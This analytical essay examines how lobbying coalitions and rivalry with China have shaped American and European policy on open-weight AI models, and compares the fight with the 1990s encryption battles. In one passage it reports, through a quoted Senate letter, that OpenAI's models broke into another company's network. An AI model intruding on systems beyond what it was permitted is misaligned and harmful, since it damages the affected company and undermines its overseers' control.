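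The agency has a real problem, because a published attack on ordinary encryption could expose banks and hospitals that need years to replace it. Researchers routinely delay publication in such cases. But a clearance rule goes much further, since it would restrict who may look for flaws at all. It would also take effect during the move to new encryption standards, which can be trusted only after people have tried and failed to break them. The pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, one source said, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Those estimates measure general ability, not skill at code-breaking, so the lead in code-breaking could be longer or shorter.

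A compulsory version of the plan would be easier to challenge in court than a limit on weights, because it would restrict mathematical papers, which people write for other people to read. So far the companies have stopped voluntarily, so there is no order for a judge to review. The NSA can make such requests of three American developers that run their own models, but it has no one to ask about a copy of an open-weight model on somebody else's machine. The second rule on its list would therefore fail as soon as an open-weight model became good enough at cryptography.

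## What the coalitions have changed in legislation and policy

As of December 2026, no American law generally prohibits companies from publishing the weights of an AI model. Defenders of open weights have lobbied for this outcome since at least 2024, but it might have come about without them. Their influence is clearest where a lawmaker rewrote a bill after they complained, and hard to detect where Congress did not act, since it takes no action on most bills.

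### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes. In its final form it covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut a model down. They would also have had to take reasonable care that the model did not help cause "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage.

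Open-weight developers objected strongly to the shutdown duty. The first version of the bill required a developer to be able to stop every copy of its model, and Meta could not stop a copy of Llama on someone else's computer. In June Wiener limited the duty to copies that the developer controlled. In August he shifted responsibility for a fine-tuned model from the original developer to anyone who spent at least $10 million fine-tuning it.

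The bill would still have required the original developer to guard against cheaper modifications, including the removal of safeguards, which costs little. Meta could have argued that it had taken reasonable care, but it could not have known in advance whether a court would agree, so the bill might have discouraged the release of future models. It would not have covered Llama 3.1 405B, which fell below the computing threshold.

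Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which all signed the open-weights letter two years later, opposed the bill. So did OpenAI and Google, which mainly sold closed models. Several Democrats in Congress also opposed it, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, who had championed the SAFE encryption bill in the 1990s. The supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and Elon Musk, who owned an AI company. Anthropic asked for changes in July, and in August it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

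The defenders of open weights very probably caused the amendments on shutdown and fine-tuning, because those amendments addressed complaints that only open developers had reason to make. The other August amendments dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic had asked for both changes, so it is less clear that the defenders of open weights caused them.

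Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Taken literally, that objection supports regulating more models, including open ones. Google, OpenAI and senior members of Newsom's own party had also pressed him, so open-weight advocates were not solely responsible for the veto.

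### The narrower state laws

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate advanced AI. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had argued that SB 1047 would harm open-source development. In its final report in June 2025, the group emphasised transparency. That September, Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It does not require them to be able to shut models down or to prevent harm from modified copies. A company can publish a model's weights as long as it follows its published framework and discloses its risk assessment.

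New York took a similar path. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed would have barred releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Illinois has since enacted SB 315, which Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) groups with the California and New York laws.

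The states regulated large developers but dropped the rules that would have been hardest for open-weight developers to follow. This is the best evidence that opposition to SB 1047 had a lasting effect. Closed developers also benefited, because they too preferred publishing safety plans to being sued over what their models did.

### Early decisions in Washington and Brussels

In October 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study open-weight models. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, collected more than 300 public comments and on 30 July 2024 advised the government to monitor the risks but not restrict releases for now. It found too little evidence to justify limits or to rule them out permanently. It also judged the models by their marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues had proposed a few months earlier. Researchers who favoured openness thus helped supply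 the test, though officials had so little evidence of harm that they might have given the same advice without it.

The Trump administration went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It let developers decide whether to publish weights and said the government should create a supportive environment for open models, partly by helping start-ups and researchers get computing power. It also told CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and official talking points.

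Companies such as Andreessen Horowitz had asked for such support, and their ally David Sacks helped write the plan. But DeepSeek had released R1 six months earlier, and the plan describes open models as having "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. Lobbying and fear of China both favored supporting open models, so the plan is poor evidence of how much each mattered.

In the European Union, open-source groups won a partial exemption from the AI Act, which became law in 2024. A developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

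The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, as Llama 3.1 405B was. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report incidents, even if the weights are public. Kimi K3 would probably not qualify for the exemption however much computation its training used, because its licence requires some businesses to obtain separate permission, and the European Commission does not treat such licences as open source.

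In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for general-purpose models with self-regulation, a position that suited the French developer Mistral, but they failed. The exemption for open-source developers looks like a real concession, though European lawmakers would not extend it to the most capable models.

### The bans floated in July 2026

The Trump administration had already held back from two kinds of restriction before Kimi K3 appeared. In early June the president signed an executive order that asks developers of advanced AI for 30 days of access before public release. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), earlier drafts asked for 90 days, and the White House postponed the signing amid concerns about overregulation. Defense One (2026) reported that the order also bars agencies from imposing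 licensing or preclearance requirements on AI products.

The second part matters more to an open-weight developer because a licence requirement could stop a release, while early access is voluntary. But the order offered little protection. Within two weeks, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence for two closed models.

The other restriction concerned the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies that Americans generally need a licence to supply. A government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported on 17 June that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. American companies published their open-weights letter five weeks later, so it cannot explain the decision.

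Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List would also have done little to stop Americans from using its weights, because the list restricts what Americans supply to a company, not what they download from it. Commerce added Z.ai to the list in January 2025, and Z.ai still published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in 2026.

The Treasury sanctions that Scott Bessent called "on the table" after K3's launch could have done much more, because sanctions can forbid Americans to do any business with a company. Under full sanctions, an American cloud company probably could not sign the agreement with Moonshot that K3's licence requires, even if a court decided that ordinary people could still download the weights. Beijing objected, and a state newspaper ran the headline *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) on 27 July.

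By then the start-ups, the signatories of the July letter and Anthropic had all opposed a broad ban. The administration did not impose one. By mid-October it had also not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The threat remained in early December, when the Business Software Alliance was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models.

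The companies' campaign is a plausible cause, since officials were considering a ban when it began and did not impose one. But the restraint had begun in June, and President Trump was preparing to host China's leader, Xi Jinping, in September. As that summit opened, Hedlin (2026) remarked in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* on how little attention policy on open-weight models had received. Two months after K3, officials in Washington seemed to feel less urgency about it.

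Developers of closed models had also begun to protect them from copying. In October Anthropic said new defences had cut by 90 to 99 per cent the usable reasoning that copiers could extract from Claude. Zhou writes that Sacks saw such defences as a reason for the government to wait. If they work, officials have less need to punish Chinese companies for distillation, though the defences do not affect models already public.

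### What Congress has considered

None of the main bills appears to have become law by early December. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will expire.

| Measure | Sponsors | Direct effect on open weights | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Gabe Evans (Republican) | Promotes American models, studies Chinese ones | Passed a House subcommittee on 1 September |
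| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Requires risk reports before some releases | In House committees in early September |
| Defence bill, section 1651 | Senate Armed Services Committee | Bars the Pentagon from using many Chinese models | Congress still working on the bill on 3 December |
| China FIREWALL Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Nick LaLota (Republican) | Bars federal agencies from using Chinese models | Introduced on 1 October |
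| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Outlaws some systems, open or closed | Introduced in September |

#### Promoting American open models

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would have the Commerce Department find out what keeps people from adopting American open models and work with companies to remove those barriers. The department would also assess models from foreign adversaries for censorship, weak safeguards, threats to data and help with weapons, and publicly compare them with American ones. A House subcommittee approved the bill five days after Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced it, according to Evans's announcement (2026) and the introduction date in PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026).

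The bill gives supporters of open weights less than they wanted. In the July letter, they asked for computing power and shared datasets, but Evans's summary mentions no grants, tax breaks or computing power. The risk assessments the bill requires cover only foreign adversaries' models.

Members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee already had a draft of the bill in June, before K3 and the July letter. The campaign may have helped the bill advance, but it did not create the idea. Concern about Chinese models was enough to attract Republicans who had no interest in Nvidia's sales or start-ups' costs.

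#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan's bill is closer to what Anthropic wants. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to publish a report on a model's risks before deploying it. Those with large revenues and AI budgets would also need continuing assessment by government-licensed outside organisations.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not ban the publication of model weights, but it lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a change that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that first sold access to a closed model and later published its weights might therefore have to report on the risks twice.

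The text also contains a version of the marginal-risk test. A developer assessing whether its model creates a catastrophic risk can ignore information that people could find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model. This would make it harder for Reflection to defend a release by pointing out that K3 already gives the same answers. The wording still leaves some room for argument, because another clause counts help with weapons only if it "is not publicly available", and anyone can download K3.

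Many open-weight models would fall below the threshold anyway. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter for each token. Reflection's Beam uses 23 billion of its parameters at a time, so it would reach the threshold after

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (6 × 23 billion) ≈ 725 trillion tokens.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens. Beam's developers may have used additional computing power in later stages of training, which also counts, but the model is almost certainly exempt, though larger future models may not be.

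The strongest power in the bill is the emergency order, which would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment if the commerce secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could last up to 45 days at first, and then for renewable 90-day periods. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Such an order could stop a release but could not recall published weights, and it would be hard to enforce against Moonshot at any time. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes another House bill, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models and would have the same limit.

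Most of the recorded dispute over the FRONTIER Act is about state laws. The bill grew out of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, released in June. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed that draft within hours, according to the law firm DLA Piper in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill from July, would still stop states from adding their own rules on matters such as catastrophic-risk audits and incident reports. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that supports AI regulation, criticises this restriction and the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

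On the right, Bolt (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target*, accused large AI companies of wanting federal regulation to limit open-source rivals. The FRONTIER Act does not fit this charge well, because its heaviest duties fall on the largest companies. The July letter cannot have produced the bill's fairly mild treatment of open weights, because the bill's text is dated 22 July, two days before the letter.

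The FRONTIER Act's slow progress is weak evidence about either coalition. In August one supporter, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI systems (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). As of 17 September, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

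#### What the government may buy

The limits that have advanced furthest are on the government's own use of Chinese models. In late July the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and other companies' tools built on its technology, and to remove them from their systems. The public learned of the order only on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*.

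The immediate effect was probably small. The order covers 102 agencies, but there was no public sign that any had been using DeepSeek, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Some of the department's reasons, such as DeepSeek's servers in China and flaws in its iPhone app, do not apply to a copy of the weights on an American server. The order matters more to software companies, which now have to check what is inside the products they sell to agencies.

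Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would go further. According to Zhou, it would bar the Defense Department from using models associated with ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, as well as models substantially derived from them by fine-tuning, distillation, merging or compression. The Pentagon therefore could not use Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2, and probably could not use Cursor's Moonshot-based Composer 2. The distillation clause would be harder to apply because a finished model may contain little evidence of which model's outputs it was trained on.

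By mid-October, the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so a provision in it has a much better chance of becoming law than a separate bill like the China FIREWALL Act. But this provision is only in the Senate version, and negotiators could drop it. On 3 December, negotiators were still weighing chip controls for the same bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

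Government purchasing rules do not treat openness itself as a danger. The White House Office of Management and Budget's 2025 memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* does not require agencies to apply its rules to models they get under free, open-source licences, though it tells them to check such models before use.

These limits have met less resistance because they do little harm to the defenders of open weights. In their July appeal, the start-ups had already accepted stricter rules for foreign adversaries' models in government systems. American open-weight developers such as Reflection may even gain customers.

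#### The superintelligence ban

Sanders and Casar's bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The ban would apply whether a developer published a system's weights or kept them private.

The bill threatens OpenAI and Anthropic at least as much as open-weight developers, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposes a general pause. The bill's failure to advance therefore does not show how strong the open-weights coalition is. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress.

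### Why the broad limits stalled

Rivalry with China explains most of the federal record since 2025. Washington has moved to promote American open models, keep Chinese ones out of government systems and restrict chips, as a government worried about Chinese AI would. The same worry can also motivate proposals to protect publishers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls for a legal safe harbour for open weights because Chinese models have become the global default.

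The November chip rule helps to distinguish rivalry from lobbying as motives for the administration's policy. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule restricts sales to outside data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House China committee, welcomed it. Commerce issued the rule even though Nvidia stood to lose sales. If the administration had been following Nvidia's interests, it would probably have left chips unrestricted, as it did open weights.

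Rivalry with China cannot explain every decision. The SB 1047 amendments, the NTIA's advice and the European exemption all came before DeepSeek's R1, when Meta's Llama models were the leading open-weight models. Lobbying by open-source developers and the lack of evidence of harm better explain those decisions. Rivalry also doesn't explain why American businesses are still allowed to use Chinese models, since a government concerned only with beating China might have banned them.

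Diplomacy explains part of that restraint. It was the reported reason for sparing DeepSeek in June, and the government made its order against the company public only after the September summit. But both that order and the chip rule were likely to annoy Beijing, and *China firmly opposes US sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports the Chinese commerce ministry's angry reply to the order. The wish to avoid friction therefore explains a delay better than it explains a lasting decision to leave private users alone.

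That makes it more plausible that the companies had influence. A ban on Chinese models would have immediately disrupted start-ups and large firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash, and its benefits were uncertain because the weights were already public. The best claim to influence that defenders of open weights have in 2026 is therefore that they helped keep Chinese models legal for private businesses. That claim is limited because Anthropic also opposed the ban and it is not publicly known how close officials came to imposing one.

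## Where the comparison with encryption holds and where it fails

People who compare open-weight models with 1990s encryption usually expect controls to burden honest companies, fail to stop anyone determined, and then collapse. Anuradha Weeraman, a software developer, argues this from experience in *Because We Can* (2026). About 25 years ago, Weeraman had a CD of OpenBSD, a free operating system, shipped to Sri Lanka. It came with a T-shirt printed with the source code of one of the system's ciphers. A programmer had written that code in Germany and the project's leader worked in Canada, so US export rules could not stop it. Weeraman thinks Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot are now putting AI beyond the reach of such rules in the same way.

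Weeraman is right that weak American exports made little difference to determined users. But Diffie and Landau found that the export controls slowed the spread of encryption among everyone else, as the security agencies wanted.

### The two technologies

| Property | Strong encryption, 1990s | Open-weight models, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of making one from scratch | A skilled programmer's time | Huge quantities of chips and electricity |
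| Producers | Hundreds, many of them small | A small group of well-funded companies near the frontier |
| Foreign supply | Over 800 products from 35 countries, few of them widely used | The best models are Chinese, and American firms use them |
| Effect of wide use | Mostly protects people, but can hide crimes | Helps ordinary users, defenders and attackers |
| What the US government mainly wants | To read messages itself | To keep dangerous abilities from others |
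| Useful life | Decades, for a sound cipher with long keys | Newer models overtake it within months |

The difference in cost matters most for future models. Daniel Bernstein's encryption program took up less than four printed pages, and a patient reader could have typed it in. Nobody can build a rival to Kimi K3 that way, so a government that wants to influence future models has only a few developers and chip suppliers to deal with. Copying and modifying a finished model is much cheaper than building one. Developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*.

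*The Crypto Wars Are Back*, a blog post by the security company Corgea, draws the comparison with encryption but concedes that a model "isn't public math" and that a restriction on a model is easier to enforce than one on encryption. This is true of a closed model such as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic could switch off for everybody in an evening, but not of a model whose weights have been published.

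The availability of foreign products is a stronger argument against controls now than it was in the 1990s. Opponents of encryption controls could list hundreds of foreign products but could not show that many people used them, whereas Airbnb and DoorDash now run Chinese models. But encryption came from 35 countries, so no single government could have cut it off, while the leading Chinese AI developers all answer to Beijing, whose draft export controls might let it hold back future releases. That would matter because model users, unlike buyers of encryption in 1999, need a better product every few months.

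The comparison is weakest on harm. Encrypting an email protects it and does nothing to anyone else. Criminals can use encryption to hide evidence, and ransomware gangs use it to lock their victims' files, but a capable model can also help them break into a computer, which a cipher cannot do. Most companies use open-weight models for routine work such as summarising support calls, where the comparison is reasonable. The calls for limits are about a small number of other uses.

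The government's aims also differ somewhat. Officials wanted key escrow so that they could read other people's messages. They can already use AI models, and mostly want to keep them from hackers, terrorists and foreign armies. That is harder, because one leaked copy can defeat the effort, while police who cannot decrypt a message may find the same evidence elsewhere. But the old export controls were also meant to keep encryption from others, and the NSA sought access in its December 2026 proposal for a first look at code-breaking discoveries.

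### The politics

Technology companies in the 1990s disagreed about how much to concede, but hardly any large American company stood to gain from the export controls. In 2026 some companies, such as Anthropic, stand to gain from limits on open weights, while others, such as Nvidia, would lose sales. Stewart Baker's rule that Silicon Valley and the privacy groups usually win together is a poor guide here because Silicon Valley is on both sides.

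Public opinion has changed too. In 1994 four out of five Americans opposed the Clipper chip, which they could easily see as a threat to their own phone calls. A limit on model weights doesn't let officials listen to anyone. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, found that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found 73 per cent at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data, which reported that figure in November, compared five surveys and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one.

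None of these results measures support for limits on open weights. A voter who fears AI may also not want three companies to control it. Still, a politician who votes for limits in 2026 has much less reason to fear the voters than one who defended Clipper in 1994.

### People and organisations in both fights

Representative Zoe Lofgren, who helped lead the campaign for the SAFE encryption bill, wrote to Scott Wiener in August 2024 to oppose SB 1047, his California AI bill. She said the bill would make developers liable for other people's misuse of their models, which would lead them to stop releasing open models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She thought no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off. She also saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

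Lofgren's two positions are consistent in spirit but rest on different grounds. SAFE would have guaranteed Americans the right to use any encryption, however strong. In 2024 she allowed that dangerous capabilities might justify precautions against open models, but said that "current evidence suggests otherwise". That evidence has since changed, at least for hacking, so a supporter of limits could accept most of her reasoning and reach the opposite conclusion about a model like GLM-5.3.

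Microsoft and IBM both joined the group that questioned Clipper in 1993, and both signed the open-weights letter of July 2026. Both times, Microsoft had a commercial interest in choosing what went into its products. According to Senator Cotton's office, it was considering DeepSeek as an option for its Copilot Cowork assistant. Apple, another early critic of Clipper, is not on the August list of signatories to the Nvidia letter.

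The Business Software Alliance (BSA) lobbied for looser encryption rules in the 1990s and now defends access to open weights. In *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026), BSA chief executive Victoria Espinel asks governments to "tie responsibility to conduct, not release". The SAFE bill applied a version of this idea by freeing encryption but making it a crime to use it to hide evidence of a felony. The principle works well for a bank that deploys a model carelessly, because regulators can find and punish it. It offers much less protection against an anonymous attacker abroad, or against anyone whose first successful attack would be a catastrophe.

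On the government's side, the Commerce Department and the NSA have imposed or sought restrictions in both periods.

### What happened to the FBI's forecast

According to Castro's *Why New Calls to Subvert Commercial Encryption Are Unjustified* (2020), an FBI unit warned in 1992 that at least 40 per cent of wiretaps would be useless by 1995 without key escrow. Key escrow never took hold, so later court statistics are a fair test of the warning, and for years they contradicted it. The Verge Today's *Government wiretaps foiled by encryption for the first time* reports that investigators reported encryption in 109 wiretap cases between 2000 and 2011, and that it never foiled a wiretap.

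The figures then changed. The table combines state and federal wiretaps. The 2010 row uses Matt Blaze's count, and the 2015 encryption figures come from The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016). The rest come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, the office's report for 2024, and a summary, *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026).

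| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Encountered encryption | Investigators could not decrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,194 | 6 | 0 |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | At least 4 |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 |

In 2025, investigators could not get past encryption in 28 per cent of the 1,735 wiretaps. Prosecutors had filed no report on 329 of them. If the encryption figures come only from prosecutors' reports, the share among reported wiretaps was about 35 per cent, close to what the FBI had predicted for the mid-1990s.

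Encryption became a problem for the police when ordinary products included it automatically. Apple and Google announced in 2014 that their phones would encrypt data by default, and in 2016 WhatsApp finished adding end-to-end encryption, which lets only the people in a conversation read its messages. This supports the NSA's view in the 1990s that encryption in popular products mattered more than encryption a few careful criminals could write for themselves.

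The warning was still exaggerated. A wiretap that picks up some unreadable messages can still be useful, since it may also pick up ordinary calls. Wiretap investigations led to 5,633 arrests in 2025, 3 per cent more than the year before. Convictions fell by 30 per cent, though they often come years after the wiretap. Like Blaze's 2010 figures, the later statistics leave out foreign intelligence and wiretaps that police never requested.

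#### Other ways to get the data

Governments also found other ways to get the data they wanted. Police could get email from the companies that stored it. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 showed that intelligence agencies were collecting data directly from popular online services. Castro adds that the NSA paid a security company to use its weakened key-generating standard by default. The 1997 experts had described the risk that strangers would use an entrance built for the government, and this happened to Juniper Networks, which makes networking equipment. In 2015 it discovered that adversaries had been able to decrypt traffic from some of its products because of the weakness in the NSA's standard.

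Police also broke into devices. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order telling Apple to help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, then dropped the case after a forensic company got in without Apple. The FBI later claimed that encryption had kept it out of nearly 7,800 devices in one year, and had to admit that the figure was greatly inflated. Castro's employer, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, opposes limits on encryption and chose these examples to support that position, but the FBI's admission damages the bureau's credibility regardless of who reports it.

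The political victory of 1999 was not permanent either. In June 2020 Senator Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would have effectively barred technology companies from using end-to-end encryption.

### Is the fear overstated this time?

The FBI misjudged how soon encryption would spread and underestimated its own ability to cope, but neither mistake applies directly to AI.

Strong encryption took more than twenty years to go from Zimmermann's PGP to a default setting on ordinary phones. Open-weight models took about five months to roughly match Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits, and criminals were using cheap open models by the autumn of 2026. A forecast about hacking is therefore unlikely to be decades early, but one about biological weapons could be, because laboratory skill spreads much more slowly than software. In the trial with 153 novices, those with AI did no better at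 the core tasks than those without it.

Society can also limit the harm from misuse without controlling anyone's model. Software companies can patch flaws and DNA suppliers can screen orders, just as the police could find evidence without breaking a cipher. But the police could look for that evidence after a crime, while patches and screening have to be in place before an attack. Both also depend on thousands of organisations, some of which will be slow to act.

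The strongest reason for treating AI differently than encryption is the size of the worst outcome. An unreadable wiretap damages one investigation, and officials can count such cases and respond if they increase. A pandemic that an open model helped someone start could kill millions of people the first time it happened, so years without one would be less reassuring than years of successful wiretaps were. This argument is easy to abuse because it can justify restricting almost anything. People who rely on it should say which test results would persuade them that a particular model is safe to publish.

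Self-interest is a reason to be cautious about the claims made in both periods. The FBI wanted new powers when it made its forecast, and Anthropic has products to sell. But officials in the 1990s kept much of their evidence secret, whereas anyone with the hardware can test GLM-5.3, and government testers in two countries have done so.

### Huawei, DJI and the Cold War

Some people who worry about Chinese AI models prefer to compare them with Chinese hardware. The chairmen cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) point to Huawei, ZTE and DJI. DJI's cheap drones became popular with American police forces, farmers and power companies before the federal government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025.

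The comparison is about dependence. It explains some of what Congress has done, but almost nothing about misuse. Sharma observes that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through government purchasing, including an order in the previous December's defence law to remove DeepSeek from Pentagon systems within 30 days.

Sharma also gives an example that suggests dependence can be reduced. In 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build a telephone network. Ethiopia accepted but then had little bargaining power, so it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some. A country that uses Chinese AI may likewise benefit more from a second supplier than from a ban.

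Another precedent is CoCom, the committee through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that CoCom's list of restricted goods kept growing, that the goods reached the Soviets anyway, and that enforcement caused bitter quarrels among allies. In 1987 American investigators found that Japanese and Norwegian companies had sold the Soviets machinery for making quieter submarine propellers.

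CoCom had some effect. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that its controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. A delay that long would be enormous in AI, where the gap is now months. But *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes much of the Soviet lag to an economy that could not make good use of the technology it did obtain, and Chinese companies do not have that problem. The comparison works for chips, which a few allied countries can withhold together, but not for published weights, because their main supplier is China, the country that CoCom's successors would be trying to restrain.

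In 1991 CoCom recommended allowing exports of mass-market encryption software, but the United States kept its stricter rules. American companies therefore had good reason to complain that they faced limits their competitors in allied countries did not. Requiring an American licence to publish model weights would revive that complaint.

Just Security's article rejects denial as a strategy for leading in AI. It accepts that export controls can gain time, but argues that restricting American open models would send the world's developers to Chinese ones. The argument is persuasive about market share, but it does not settle whether a government should let companies publish a model that makes attacks much easier, since losing customers may sometimes be the lesser harm.

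### Controls that unite opponents, and controls that divide them

The encryption export rules united companies because they hurt nearly every seller and gave none a clear advantage. Requiring a licence to publish any weights, or banning private use of open models, would probably have a similar effect. Start-ups, cloud companies and chip makers would all lose something, and civil-liberties groups would have free-speech grounds to challenge either measure.

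The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came closest to this, although it restricted closed models. Two Democrats and two Republicans asked the Commerce Department for the legal authority and technical evidence behind the order (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In August, a Senate letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and said it encouraged buyers to adopt Chinese open-weight models. The free-market R Street Institute made the same complaint in *Model Panic*. Even Palantir, a defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open weights so that they could "control their fate", according to Lawfare.

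Not all of these critics wanted less regulation. The Senate letter also says the government "cannot be passive" after OpenAI's models broke into another company's network, and Jay Obernolte, one of the two Republicans, is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. They all opposed a sudden order with little public explanation. Some of them would not oppose a rule with published evidence and a right of appeal.

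Compulsory government access would probably unite people against it too. The NSA's unpopular proposals on code-breaking research resemble the 1990s demand for spare encryption keys more closely than any limit on model weights does.

Chip controls divide the same companies, because Nvidia loses sales while Anthropic's Chinese competitors lose computing power. Limits on Chinese models in government systems also divide them. The start-ups have accepted such limits, and American developers may gain customers, but BSA wants purchasing rules to stay neutral towards open models. Compulsory testing before release would divide Anthropic, which has asked for it, from open-weight developers, who would find the tests harder to pass.

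The government can also use concessions to win over part of a coalition, as it did with the telephone companies in the 1994 wiretap law and with the firms that joined the Key Recovery Alliance. An administration that wanted to require tests of the most capable open models could exempt small developers and universities and pay for the testing. It could also offer the computing power and shared datasets that the July letter's signatories have requested.
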